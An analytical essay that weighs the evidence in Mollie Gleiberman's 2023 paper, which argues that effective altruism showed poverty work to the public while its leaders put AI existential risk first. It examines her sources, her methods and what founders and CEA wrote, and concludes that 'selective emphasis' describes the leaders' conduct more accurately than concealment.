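# The evidence in Mollie Gleiberman's paper on effective altruism's public and core priorities

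## What Gleiberman claims and how she gathered her evidence

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* is a 63-page discussion paper about effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and social movement that seeks to help others as much as possible, using evidence and reasoning. Mollie Gleiberman published it in April 2023, when she was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman writes that most outsiders associate EA with donations to well-tested charities in poor countries, and she argues that this picture was wrong from the beginning. She says the movement's leaders cared most about threats to humanity's survival, especially from artificial intelligence, and that the fight against poverty brought them credibility and recruits.

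The paper appeared in a series from Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy. The institute describes the series as peer reviewed, and Gleiberman thanks two anonymous reviewers. The paper is still less formal than a journal article, since the institute invites comments on the text and leaves the author free to publish it elsewhere. Gleiberman presents it as one chapter of a book-length study. The University of Antwerp's *Doctoral research* page lists a project of hers whose title begins "Predict and control", but neither the book nor a finished thesis seems to have been published. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, wrongly calls the paper a dissertation.

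A second chapter, *Effective Altruism* (2023), subtitled "Doing transhumanism better", came out as a working paper in the same month. The chair of the institute's research commission vets the papers in that series, which exists to publish findings quickly. In the chapter, Gleiberman calls EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology. The discussion paper aims more narrowly to show that two versions of EA existed side by side.

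### The movement and its two versions

EA grew out of two projects that began in 2007. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how many lives they save or improve per dollar. In Oxford, a philosophy student named Toby Ord proposed Giving What We Can on an online forum for utilitarians, and in 2009 he relaunched it with a fellow student, William MacAskill. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to the organisations that could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was founded in February 2012 and brought both Oxford projects into one organisation. It runs the movement's forum and conferences and supports local groups.

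The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, began as an offshoot of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. It spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made a priority of AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In this debate the concern is mostly existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that concept in the early 2000s and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to study such risks. Longtermism, a later label, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it is that far more people may live in the future than are alive today.

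Gleiberman wants to correct a story that many journalists told when MacAskill published a book on longtermism in 2022. They wrote that a movement of frugal donors who bought malaria nets had changed course after it met Silicon Valley money and Bostrom's ideas. She uses "public-facing EA", a phrase from a 2017 CEA document, for the poverty-focused version that the public and newcomers saw. She calls the priorities of leaders, funders and the most engaged members "core EA".

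A table in the paper compares what the same terms mean in public-facing and core EA. The most important are "impartiality" and "evidence and reason". In public-facing EA, impartiality means that people matter equally wherever they were born, so a donor in London should look first to the poorest countries. In core EA, it means that people matter equally whenever they are born, so the donor should look first to people not yet born. "Evidence and reason" in public-facing EA means randomised controlled trials, in which researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. In core EA, it means expected-value reasoning, which means multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability. By that calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving 8,000 for certain, though someone has to estimate that probability because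 no trial can measure it.

The table is useful, but its cells are Gleiberman's own paraphrases, and its two columns are less opposed than they look. A person can think that neither distance nor date of birth affects what a life is worth. Someone who first accepted this about distance and later about date of birth has extended a principle, and was not necessarily hiding anything. Gleiberman also leaves out animal welfare "for simplicity", although it was a visible EA cause throughout and fits neither the poverty story nor the AI one.

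Gleiberman argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" turn the double meanings into a strategy. She calls such phrases "glittering generalities", a term from a 1939 study of propaganda for words that an audience approves of without asking what the speaker means by them. In her account, listeners who had heard about malaria nets assumed the phrases referred to poverty, while leaders could mean extinction. If anyone complained later, leaders could reply that poverty had only ever been an example. This is the strategic ambiguity that the paper's title refers to.

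### Four claims of rising strength

Gleiberman does not number her claims, but her thesis comes apart into four, and each is harder to prove than the one before.

1. **The public wrongly took EA to be about global poverty.** Press coverage or opinion polls could show what people believed, and Gleiberman cites a long list of journalists and academics who treated EA as a method of giving to the poor. "Wrongly" calls for something different, namely a measure of what the movement actually did with its money and its members' careers.
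2. **Leaders prioritised existential risk from the start.** This needs statements by the founders, from around 2009 to 2012, that rank existential risk above poverty, or a record of how they spent their time and money in those years. Proof of interest falls short, because people work on many things that they do not put first.
3. **Leaders deliberately said different things to different audiences.** A gap between introductory and internal material is easy to find and proves little on its own, since most introductions leave out what insiders argue about. Intention shows up in plans and in advice about messaging, and it matters whether the people who gave the advice had any say over what the public heard.
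4. **Poverty work was "merely a first step in converting new recruits".** Here everything hangs on "merely". Leaders may have noticed that poverty brought people in, and been glad of it, and still have valued the work for its own sake. To establish the claim one would have to show that they saw little other point in it. Large and sustained support for poverty charities, where no recruits were to be had, would count heavily against it.

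The claims can be judged separately. A reader could accept that the public misread EA, and even that some leaders kept quiet about their real priorities, and still reject the word "merely".

Gleiberman points out that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can. The philosopher Alice Crary draws on much the same history in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), but she makes a weaker claim that is easy to confuse with Gleiberman's claim about the leaders' early priorities. Crary writes that early EA "wasn't AI-oriented", though it came out of circles that were already discussing advanced AI. Such ties support Crary's claim well, but they do not show what Ord would have put first in 2009.

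Some of Gleiberman's concessions narrow the dispute further. She writes that she has no doubt everyone working under the banner of EA sincerely believes they are doing good, and she accepts that longtermists hold their view out of real conviction. She also grants that leaders disagree among themselves, and that some deeply involved members know all about the turn to AI and still put present-day causes first. The remaining question is whether leaders were open about their priorities. The leaders' disagreement is a bigger problem for her argument, because it is hard to say that leaders with mixed priorities treat poverty work merely as bait. She answers that a small inner circle keeps winning the arguments, largely through its influence over funding. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article leaves out these qualifications and concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new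 members.

### Four years of reading

Gleiberman worked as an online ethnographer. For four years she read and collected material from the movement's public websites and forums as a non-participant observer. She opened no accounts, posted nothing and stayed out of private chat groups. She began with search-engine results about EA and followed the links to further people, blogs and organisations. She built a database of more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them for the paper. Most date from 2006 to 2022.

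About a quarter of the texts Gleiberman analysed, 1,197, came from three forums. The EA Forum supplied 849, and LessWrong, the forum of the "rationalist" community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, supplied 242. The other 106 came from Felicifia, the utilitarian forum where Ord first proposed Giving What We Can and which became inactive in 2014. Her other material includes strategy documents, handbooks, tax forms, grant databases, podcasts and recordings of meetings. She drew on the online output of more than 233 organisations and on the personal sites of about 90 leaders and influential members.

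Gleiberman read the texts closely for recurring themes, without deciding on the themes beforehand. She used web archives, chiefly the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to see how organisations had reworded their mission statements over the years and to recover pages they had deleted. She also traced the flow of money between funders and organisations.

Gleiberman did not interview anyone, because CEA takes great care over how outsiders see the movement and she thought members would probably be less candid in interviews than in their public discussions. CEA advises members to consult it before they speak to journalists or researchers, and she lists some twenty official and informal guides on how to talk about EA. An exchange with CEA seems to have reinforced her view. In October 2022 she asked whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. CEA asked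 why she wanted to know, then stopped replying. She got the title deeds from the land registry.

### What a collection like this can establish

The method's main strength is that other people can check it. Gleiberman quotes at length and gives links, so readers can open most of the posts and read the quotations in context. Old forum threads also have an advantage over memories, because nobody in 2011 was writing with the controversies of 2022 in mind. But she withholds, for sound ethical reasons, the name of one pseudonymous writer whom she identifies as a leader of Giving What We Can, so readers must take that person's standing partly on trust.

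Gleiberman gave priority to forum posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had recommended, and posts about outreach and how to communicate EA. This is a sensible way to find out how a movement talks about its image, but it also guarantees that the sample will contain many posts about image. She also read the most popular posts each week, whatever their subject, which partly corrects for this, but she does not report what share of the sample they make up.

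Gleiberman also draws her sample broadly. She counts "rationalist" and "transhumanist" organisations as affiliated with EA, and her reading list includes old transhumanist mailing lists. An appendix of EA organisations includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the maker of a note-taking app. A broader sample of LessWrong and related communities will contain more talk of AI, and some of the speakers may never have had any say in what EA told the public.

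The paper contains no coding scheme, meaning written rules for deciding whether a text counts as public-facing or core, or as evidence of a deliberate strategy. Without such rules, a second researcher cannot sort the same 4,836 texts and compare results. Gleiberman's categories may also build in her conclusion. She calls people who think EA is about poverty "grassroots effective altruists" and places them at the movement's edge, which makes it less surprising that the centre looks devoted to AI. She can also count statements that seem to contradict her as support. If a leader explains that poverty was only an illustration of a general principle, she reads this as the plausible deniability that vague language was meant to provide. She may be right, but a leader who was telling the truth would have said the same thing.

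The largest gap in the evidence is that Gleiberman does not report how often any theme occurs, or how many statements by leaders contradict it. If a researcher quoted thirty posts in which influential members recommend keeping quiet about AI in public, readers could not tell whether they were thirty out of forty posts on the subject or thirty out of a thousand. The posts would show who held the view and when. A single authentic post from 2012 is enough to refute the claim that no leader took existential risk seriously before the Silicon Valley money arrived. But quotations alone cannot show that a view was typical, or that it guided what CEA did.

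Qualitative researchers often don't report frequencies, and Gleiberman describes her paper as mainly descriptive, a "narrow but deep sliver" of a larger project. But her conclusions are broader. She writes about what "most EAs" endorse and what "the movement's founders and core leaders" prioritised. To support her claim that there is a single core agenda, she cites a "high level of conformity" in leaders' statements, but she doesn't report what proportion of those statements agree.

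## What the movement's leaders wrote in public and among themselves

Gleiberman's central example is William MacAskill, whose account of his own conversion seems to clash with something he wrote ten years earlier. In 2022 he published *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism. He wrote in the New York Times that August that "it took me a long time to come around to longtermism" and that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold". In the book he says he tried to make "the case for longtermism that would have convinced me a decade ago". Gleiberman contrasts these statements with a forum post he wrote in June 2012, four months after he and his colleagues founded CEA. The post said that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and "often are convinced" by them.

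Both statements can be true. The 2012 post describes what tends to happen to new members, and Gleiberman is right that MacAskill approved of it. But he did not say how he ranked the causes himself, and he could have been pleased that newcomers took the argument seriously without yet accepting its conclusion. The dates also fit, since "a decade ago" means 2012, when by his own account he still needed convincing. Gleiberman cites four more posts from 2010 to 2012 in which MacAskill included existential risk when describing his organisations, but she quotes no line in which he puts it first.

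MacAskill wrote the post in a thread about donations to CEA on Felicifia, a forum where several of the leading contributors already cared about existential risk. If leaders adjusted their words to their audience, as Gleiberman believes, he had a motive to do so here, because potential donors on the forum would have liked to hear that people who joined the movement to fight poverty often moved on to existential risk.

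The old posts are stronger evidence against the impression, left by the 2022 publicity, that longtermism was new to EA. A reader of the New York Times essay could easily have drawn that conclusion, because MacAskill, EA's best-known member, had been slow to accept longtermism. But he had known since at least 2012 that people in the movement he was building were coming to accept the arguments for it. The passages Gleiberman quotes from the publicity contain nothing false about this, but they omit it.

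Gleiberman does not use some remarks by MacAskill that would have supported her argument better. In 2022 Rob Wiblin, a former executive director of CEA, interviewed him on the 80,000 Hours podcast and suggested that *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction to EA, had played down longtermism. MacAskill answered that a book fully representing his and his colleagues' thinking "would've been broader than the particular focus". He had to agree the contents with his publishers, who didn't want the book to seem too weird and disliked his plan to include much more about animals.

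His example was animals, not AI, and a publisher's wish to sell books is different from a movement's plan for recruitment. Still, he was admitting that the most popular introduction to EA presented a narrower view than he held. The admission also weakens his account of his conversion. In a tweet that year, he described the book as "all about" helping the extreme poor and cited it as a sign of where his energy used to go, but if the book was narrower than his thinking, it is poor evidence of what he thought.

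### What the founders were working on

Toby Ord knew about existential risk well before he thought of Giving What We Can. In the acknowledgements of his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord writes that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, and that they have talked about it ever since. Bostrom also helped create Giving What We Can's first logo. But the 2004 paper that Gleiberman cites as their early collaboration is about human enhancement, not extinction, so it doesn't show how Ord ranked the causes.

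Jason Matheny is another link between global health and existential risk. Ord credits him with the idea of using public-health statistics to compare charities, the method that made EA's name in global health. By 2006, Matheny was already arguing that work against existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations.

Gleiberman's reference list includes better evidence of early priorities, a 2010 blog post by Wiblin called "Why existential risk is the most important thing". The title ranks existential risk first, and Wiblin was CEA's executive director from 2013 to 2015. Gleiberman mentions only that he blogged about such themes. The post supports her argument that leaders put existential risk first, at least in Wiblin's case. It gives much less support to her argument that they kept this to themselves, because he published it on the open web under his own name.

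Nick Beckstead's case supports Gleiberman on both points. In 2010 he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, and in 2012 he helped found CEA. In between, newspapers and television covered him as a graduate student who had pledged much of his future income to poor people abroad. At the time he was writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk. An extract won a competition run by Bostrom's institute, and he finished the thesis in 2013 as *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

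The contrast is real, but part of it has an innocent explanation. Reporters had come to write about the pledge, which at the time covered only poverty, so a student who had taken it would naturally talk about poverty. He could be sincere about his donations while his research led him to other concerns. Gleiberman's evidence shows that a founder's scholarly work and public image differed in focus for about three years. To show that he misled anyone, she would need an interview in which someone asked what he thought mattered most and he gave an answer he didn't believe, and she has none.

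### Advice about EA's "public face"

The posts about what the public ought to hear are more damaging, but their value as evidence depends heavily on who wrote them, since a blogger's advice is not CEA's policy.

The earliest example comes from the pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, who posted on Felicifia as "Utilitymonster". In June 2011 a high-school student remarked there that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, seemed to talk only about "lives saved". Utilitymonster thought this was right, and that the project should "talk about lives saved with their public face", discuss existential risk only with its most committed members, and direct resources to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity came up.

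This quotation is the paper's strongest evidence that leaders deliberately told different audiences different things. The speaker held an office, described giving two groups different messages, and recommended doing so eight months before CEA existed. But it is still one person's opinion of a project they did not claim to run. Utilitymonster also estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk, though the "hardcore" members were.

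Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, went further. In 2013 he wrote on LessWrong that the rest of EA was important "only insofar as they raise visibility" and draw people into "the actual plot". This closely matches the view that Gleiberman attributes to the movement's founders, that poverty work was merely a first step in converting recruits. But Yudkowsky did not run CEA and was describing his own view. He had also been campaigning about AI for more than a decade, so people were unlikely to mistake him for an anti-poverty activist.

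In 2015 Yudkowsky told Wiblin, a senior figure at CEA, on Facebook that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". He argued that only "sending money to Africa" immediately strikes people as good, and he also ruled out animal welfare and Open Philanthropy as the public face. He said he had made the point repeatedly. Gleiberman does not show that Wiblin or anyone else at CEA acted on the advice.

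Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, did not run CEA, but he had some part in what newcomers read. In 2012 the 80,000 Hours website carried his essay arguing that anyone who spends $800 on a laptop has let an African child die. In September 2015 he wrote on a popular public blog that even supporters of AI charities like himself "agree that we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

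In another post from 2015, Alexander claimed that "everyone" agreed existential risk was not the most useful public face for EA. Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, was not so sure. In 2016 he suggested that the movement talk more about subjects between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity and macroeconomic policy. He also wondered whether a Facebook group with more than 9,000 members was part of the "public face", and whether people should therefore discuss only poverty charities there. His uncertainty suggests that members had not agreed on a rule of silence.

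Jonas Vollmer's remark carries more weight, because he was talking about an organisation he had helped to lead. Raising for Effective Giving belonged to a cluster of Swiss and German groups, and in 2018 he wrote on Facebook that it "prioritizes long-term future causes, it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". He plainly admitted that the organisation's appeals did not match its priorities. A donor who gave to a poverty charity would still have been helping the poor, as intended, so this does not amount to a bait-and-switch. The remark is also about one fundraising group in 2018, and does not show what CEA's founders intended in 2012.

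Gleiberman treats Oliver Habryka less fairly. In 2021 he managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, one of CEA's donor funds, and led the team behind LessWrong. She writes that he kept supporting non-longtermist causes only to preserve the public's perception of the movement. In the passage she quotes, he says his "primary reason", not his only one, is that EA would otherwise break "implicit promises" it had made to the outside world. Wanting to keep those promises doesn't necessarily mean he was worried about appearances. Her wider point still holds, because Habryka adds that without the promises he would deprioritise "basically all the non-longtermist things", and he took it for granted that outsiders had been led to expect something else.

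In a 2022 comment on whether EA should talk about "longtermism" or "existential risk", MacAskill favoured a "toolkit of memes" that people could choose from to suit the context. Gleiberman takes this as proof that leaders want whatever message works best. She does not address his condition that these should be memes "that we believe". Every campaign chooses whichever of its sincere arguments suits its audience. This becomes misleading when the speaker knows that the listeners would decide differently if they heard the rest.

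In 2017 Ozy Brennan, a prominent blogger in the movement with no formal role that Gleiberman mentions, published an essay called "Against EA PR". It urged members to name whatever cause they thought best, even if the answer put people off. Brennan also wrote that much introductory material used poverty examples, including articles by people Brennan knew for certain donated only to MIRI. This is the paper's best testimony that some authors followed the advice to keep quiet about the causes they favored. Brennan named nobody and gave no numbers, so the essay doesn't show how many authors did this or whether any of them held office. It also makes it harder to treat the tactic as the settled policy of a united core, since an insider was attacking it in public.

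The argument continued in 2026, though the sides had changed. Bensinger accused effective altruists of being too strategic about how they presented their views on AI instead of simply saying what they thought. Alexander replied that he had seen little lying or even shyness, except from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence, he pointed to alarming public statements by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. Bensinger then called his original post sloppy and said that EA's net effect on existential risk from AI was probably positive, though he was highly uncertain.

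Yudkowsky voiced a similar suspicion, that EA's milder warnings about superintelligence owed a lot to what people can say "in polite company". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, replied, speaking only for himself, that his own view had been close to Yudkowsky's since 2010. These disputes are about how bluntly to warn people about AI, not whether the movement used poverty as a cover for its concern with AI. They show that people close to the movement still suspect it of managing its message, but they are weak evidence about what its founders were doing a decade earlier.

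### Hidden in plain sight

Gleiberman says that the existential-risk agenda was "hidden in plain sight", but her sources support "in plain sight" much better than "hidden". By May 2012 80,000 Hours, which gave careers advice to students, had a page on Bostrom's institute among the causes on its public website. That spring it also interviewed Muehlhauser, then at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), about research on existential risk, and advertised for people to do research for the institute. It also ran an interview with Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, about living to 1,000. Gleiberman cites these pages to prove that the interest in existential risk was old, but they also show that an ordinary visitor could have found it.

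Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty inspired much of EA's public message, also wrote about the subject. In 2013 he published an article with Beckstead and Matt Wage called "Preventing human extinction". The last chapter of his popular book *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) covers Bostrom's argument and MIRI's case for making advanced AI friendly. But Singer played these ideas down, describing them as "the further reaches of conversations" among the more philosophical members and telling readers who found them strange to "never mind". Gleiberman suggests that Singer took his younger colleagues' interest for a thought experiment. If so, he made an honest mistake, and his readers learned that the idea existed but got the wrong impression of its importance.

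Leaders later tried to correct the public's picture of EA. MacAskill wrote in a 2019 academic volume that CEA's understanding of EA was "quite different" from that of many in the general public. A year later, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours complained in an article on misconceptions about EA that people equated it with donations to proven poverty charities.

"Selective emphasis" is a more accurate term than "hidden" for how the leaders treated existential risk in public. Gleiberman quotes none who denied caring about it, so this was not concealment in the ordinary sense. But information can be public and still reach very few people. Between 2013 and 2015, MacAskill wrote regularly for the news site Quartz and gave a TEDx talk, and Singer gave a TED talk that brought EA a large audience. Someone who knew the movement only through these would have had little reason to look up a careers website's page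 about an Oxford institute. Selective emphasis is a lesser charge than concealment, but it is still serious if the leaders knew what people were inferring and found it useful.

### From ambiguity to intent

One reply to Gleiberman is that the ambiguity is inherent in the idea, so nobody had to plan it. People can sincerely agree to "do the most good you can" and still support different causes, because choosing a cause requires further assumptions. Someone who thinks we cannot predictably influence the distant future will favor malaria nets or economic growth. Someone who thinks we can influence it, that it matters enormously, and that extinction is the greatest threat to it will favor AI safety.

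This explains why the double meanings exist without assuming a plot. It doesn't explain Utilitymonster's advice, though, because a phrase can be both naturally vague and convenient. Leaders also seem to have thought about how broad the idea should be. In a paper on how to define EA, MacAskill called the task "a matter of engineering". He wanted a definition that matched what the movement's members and leaders actually did and that had "as much public value as possible". He chose a broad definition deliberately, but wanting to make an idea useful to the public is different from wanting to mislead them.

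Gleiberman also accuses EA of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a controversial claim and falling back on a safe one when challenged. Defenders answer that the safe claim is the one they most want people to accept, since few people make any serious effort to do good effectively. This is a fair answer from someone who would be content if a new member gave to malaria charities for life, but by his own account Yudkowsky would not have been.

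Some discretion might be legitimate in any case. In *Esoteric Altruism* (2023), which does not discuss Gleiberman, the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks whether the aim of doing the most good could defeat itself, so that its supporters would do better to hide it or even give it up. He considers EA "partly esoteric", meaning that it calls for some indirect reasoning and some discretion about which ideas to promote and when, and he finds this no more troubling than the discretion that many other projects need. Systematic deception would be more troubling, because many people think it wrong in itself, and it is hard to maintain and likely to come out.

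Sebo defends caution on the grounds that some ideas are dangerous. Longtermism, for instance, could help people excuse definite harm to those alive now for a possible benefit to many more people in the future. He therefore suggests that effective altruists promote it only together with safeguards such as respect for rights. Yudkowsky and Alexander wanted caution for a different reason: they thought talk of AI would put people off. Sebo's argument does not justify keeping quiet about ideas because they are embarrassing. He also observes that people may feel misled when the ideas in a project's name have little to do with its daily work, as they might if an astronomy club called itself a string theory club. Many who joined EA for its work on poverty could make a similar complaint.

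The weakest step in Gleiberman's argument is her use of "plausible deniability", as her treatment of Karnofsky shows. At a GiveWell board meeting in January 2013, he said that he had never believed evidence was "the only path" to doing the most good, and that there had been reasons to focus on proven programmes at first. Gleiberman reports him as saying that proven programmes "had never really been part of GiveWell's vision", a much stronger claim. She then places it among the "inward-facing" statements that leaders could produce whenever critics accused them of relying too much on trials. But GiveWell posted the record of the meeting on its website within months, and it had publicly announced its search for unproven but promising projects in 2011.

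In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that his views on AI were "very far from where I expected to end up" when he set out to do good. This appears to count against the idea that the founders had AI in mind from the start, but Gleiberman presents it as an example of how leaders help followers through a disorienting change of belief. So she treats a leader's public praise of trials as the public face, his doubts about them in a meeting as the core view, and his public statement that he changed his mind as a way to ease the change for others. Each reading is possible, but together they leave almost nothing a leader could say that would count against her argument. An early private message in which a founder ranked poverty above extinction might count against it, but Gleiberman does not say whether she looked for one.

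The same difficulty affects anything leaders say now. In a 2025 interview, MacAskill argued that donations from ordinary people still matter, even though EA has acquired very rich backers. He may sincerely believe this, since he has promoted such giving since 2009. But the interview could also fit Gleiberman's 2023 argument that leaders were returning to the theme of giving to restore the movement's credibility.

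## Recruitment documents and surveys of members and leaders

Forum posts show what individuals thought the public should hear. For CEA's own plans, Gleiberman relies mainly on two models of community building. One sorts people by how involved they are with EA, and the other describes how CEA hoped to get them more involved. She dates the first to 2019, but CEA had published both by 1 May 2018, when it introduced them in its newsletter *CEA update, May 2018*.

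CEA's *The Concentric Circles model* depicts the movement as rings, with the most engaged people in the middle. Engagement consists of knowing and liking EA's ideas, devoting resources to them, and spending time with the community. CEA's *The funnel model* applies a marketing strategy to these rings. Just as a business tries to turn readers into customers and customers into regulars, CEA ran projects to draw people from each ring into the next one inward.

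| Level | Who belongs to it | How CEA tried to draw people in |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who might like EA but have not engaged with it | None |
| Followers | People who have spent a couple of hours on EA and find it plausible, but do not act on it | Newsletter, local groups |
| Participants | People who understand the main ideas and want to act on them, for example by using EA research to choose charities | Local groups, Giving What We Can, locally run conferences, online content |
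| Contributors | People who have spent weeks or months on EA and will make significant sacrifices, such as pledging a tenth of their income | The main EA Global conferences, internships |
| Core | People who devote their careers and most of their resources to EA's ideas | Grants, and events and coaching for individuals |
| Leadership | Core members who run major organisations or shape the movement's thinking | No direct attempt to change its size or make-up, but events such as the Leaders' Forum |

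Gleiberman, not CEA, assigned causes to these levels. She puts poverty at the top of the funnel, along with mainstream animal welfare and some concern about climate change and pandemics, and AI safety and existential risk at the bottom. She also defines the core more narrowly than CEA does, writing that its members typically contribute through their careers rather than through donations. CEA's definition includes people who "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. A banker who gave most of her income to malaria charities and kept up with EA's ideas would therefore belong to the core under CEA's definition.

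People in the movement had noticed the link between the funnel and the causes before Gleiberman wrote about it. In 2017, a year before CEA published its funnel, Hurford and Barnett wrote in *Have EA priorities changed over time* that "the top of the EA outreach funnel is most relatable to newcomers (poverty)", while AI, towards the bottom, appealed more with time. They were interpreting answers to a survey of members, not writing for CEA. Their remark doesn't show that CEA designed the funnel to produce this pattern.

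CEA's neutral wording is still compatible with Gleiberman's reading. The funnel page mentions helping people to work full-time on "some of the world's most pressing problems", and AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of these since 2016. When CEA gave examples of communities within EA, it named AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare, but not poverty. On the other hand, CEA gave Bill Gates as its example of a person with enormous impact and little engagement, and credited him with doing more good than nearly anyone in EA. It also wanted members at every stage to have "as accurate an understanding of effective altruism as possible", which fits poorly with the idea that it relies on a misunderstanding.

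Gleiberman writes that the goal was to move as many people as possible to the core, but in 2018 CEA was more selective. In *Models of Community Building*, it said it expected the biggest gains from people who were already highly engaged. *A model of an EA group*, a guide for local organisers, likewise prioritised getting a few people all the way through the funnel over getting everyone to the next stage. The guide defined success as a high-impact career and asked organisers to ensure members thought carefully about which actions would do the most good. Agarwalla and Khandelwal, who consider the funnel the most prominent of EA's few models of community building, point out that its stages depend on how much a person contributes to the movement's goals. It therefore matters a good deal who sets those goals, but the funnel page doesn't specify this.

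### Away from the mass media and back

Between 2013 and 2016, EA's leaders tried to reach a wide audience through popular books, talks and newspaper columns. Gleiberman argues that they wanted to build a broad base of supporters who cared about poverty, and then recruit the people in it who were sympathetic to their other aims.

CEA then changed course. Kerry Vaughan, who worked there on community building, explained why in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017). He compared the mass media to the children's game of Telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players pass it on. He argued that EA consists of many connected ideas, most of which a short article has to leave out. He judged each method of communication by how many ideas it could carry, how deeply it could explore them, how much feedback it allowed, and whether the setting made people willing to change their minds. An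 argument about politics on Twitter failed on all four criteria, while long conversations and conferences did well.

Vaughan also worried about first impressions. He drew on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt in which publicity can make people aware of EA without making them like it. Such publicity may win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who could ever be won over.

Vaughan's main example was earning to give. MacAskill had explained the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper, and the press reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan also complained of hearing that EA meant making as much money as possible and giving it to GiveWell's charities. If leaders had wanted the public to keep believing this, CEA would have had little reason to treat it as an error and change its strategy. But Vaughan admitted that MacAskill and others had given interviews expecting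 the public to get a simplified picture, in the hope that a larger audience would be worth the "inevitable simplifications and distortions".

Some people in the movement also worried that the simple message attracted the wrong recruits. Gleiberman quotes notes from a 2014 conversation about marketing between Michael Bitton and Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford. They thought some people might accept "the more mainstream global poverty angle" and be put off by the rest, and they wanted recruits who were "more EA". This fits her picture of a movement with a hidden core, but their list of off-putting topics also included polyamory and the ethics of terraforming, and most of the topics on it were nobody's top priority.

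By 2021 leaders were turning back to wider outreach. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours warned that unless EA reached new people again, it would run out of moderately engaged members who could become highly engaged. Todd was treating newcomers as a supply of future core members, but he did not say which cause they should end up in. In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum more bluntly called work on global poverty an "unobjectionable gateway drug". This was one user's view, and Gleiberman does not say that the user held any office.

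### "Talk about lives saved"

The most explicit advice about recruitment comes from Utilitymonster, who suggested in the Felicifia thread *making a utilitarian charity* (2011) that High Impact Careers, later 80,000 Hours, should talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Gleiberman's reference list gives a date in June, but the thread began in October and the exchange took place on 4 November, three months before CEA's founding.

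The contributors were discussing whether to start an openly utilitarian charity. Utilitymonster opposed the idea because the label seemed both too abstract and too specific to catch on, and because people with other moral views often reach similar conclusions in practice. The student who had started the thread was not persuaded, and thought it seemed "a far cry" from projects about the third world to wild animals and AI. The student also argued that if only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's members cared about existential risk, an openly utilitarian group a fifth of its size would produce more people who did.

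Utilitymonster answered with the advice about lives saved, then made a forecast that Gleiberman does not quote. They were 80% confident that High Impact Careers would eventually do more to reduce existential risk than a careers network devoted to it. They added that Giving What We Can "could pretty easily open up to x-risk giving in the future".

These omitted lines support Gleiberman's case better than the ones she quotes. The forecast shows that a leader of Giving What We Can expected talking about lives saved to do more for work on existential risk than an open appeal would. Without the forecast, the advice could mean that existential risk was a side interest, worth funding only if "some excellent x-risk opportunity arises". The replies discussed how many members a utilitarian charity could attract, and nobody in the thread objected to having one message for the public and another for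 insiders.

It is still one person's advice. Six months later, 80,000 Hours had a page about Bostrom's institute on its public website, which suggests that the organisation did not follow the advice for long, if at all.

### Warnings and members' accounts

By 2019 organisers were getting different advice. EA Hub, a website with resources for local groups, agreed that poverty and animal welfare were easier subjects to open with than AI safety or the suffering of wild animals, but warned that mentioning only the less controversial causes "might be misleading". Someone who came for evidence-based work on poverty could arrive at an event about speculative research and feel that the organisers had used a "bait and switch". Gleiberman presents this as advice on avoiding the perception of a trick, but in the passage she quotes, EA Hub also concedes that leaving out the other causes could actually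 mislead people. The passage suggests, too, that the complaint had become common enough to need an answer.

Jan Kulveit, who later ran a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, joined the movement in 2016, when most of its outward-facing material was about poverty. He went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the leading members thought, and learned that most of them considered the far future more promising. He agreed with them, but wrote in 2018 that the gap had made him uneasy and that, "with some exaggeration", it resembled "a conspiracy or a church". His account supports Gleiberman's claim that the public message differed from the core's views. It also shows that a curious newcomer could discover the difference by attending one event.

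In 2022, a forum user called Jeremy described a slower change. He had come to EA for GiveWell's top charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched", because to him EA meant openness about causes. Another user had felt "a vague obligation to join in" because the clever people he trusted were longtermists. This points to social pressure, which can change people's minds even when nobody is hiding anything.

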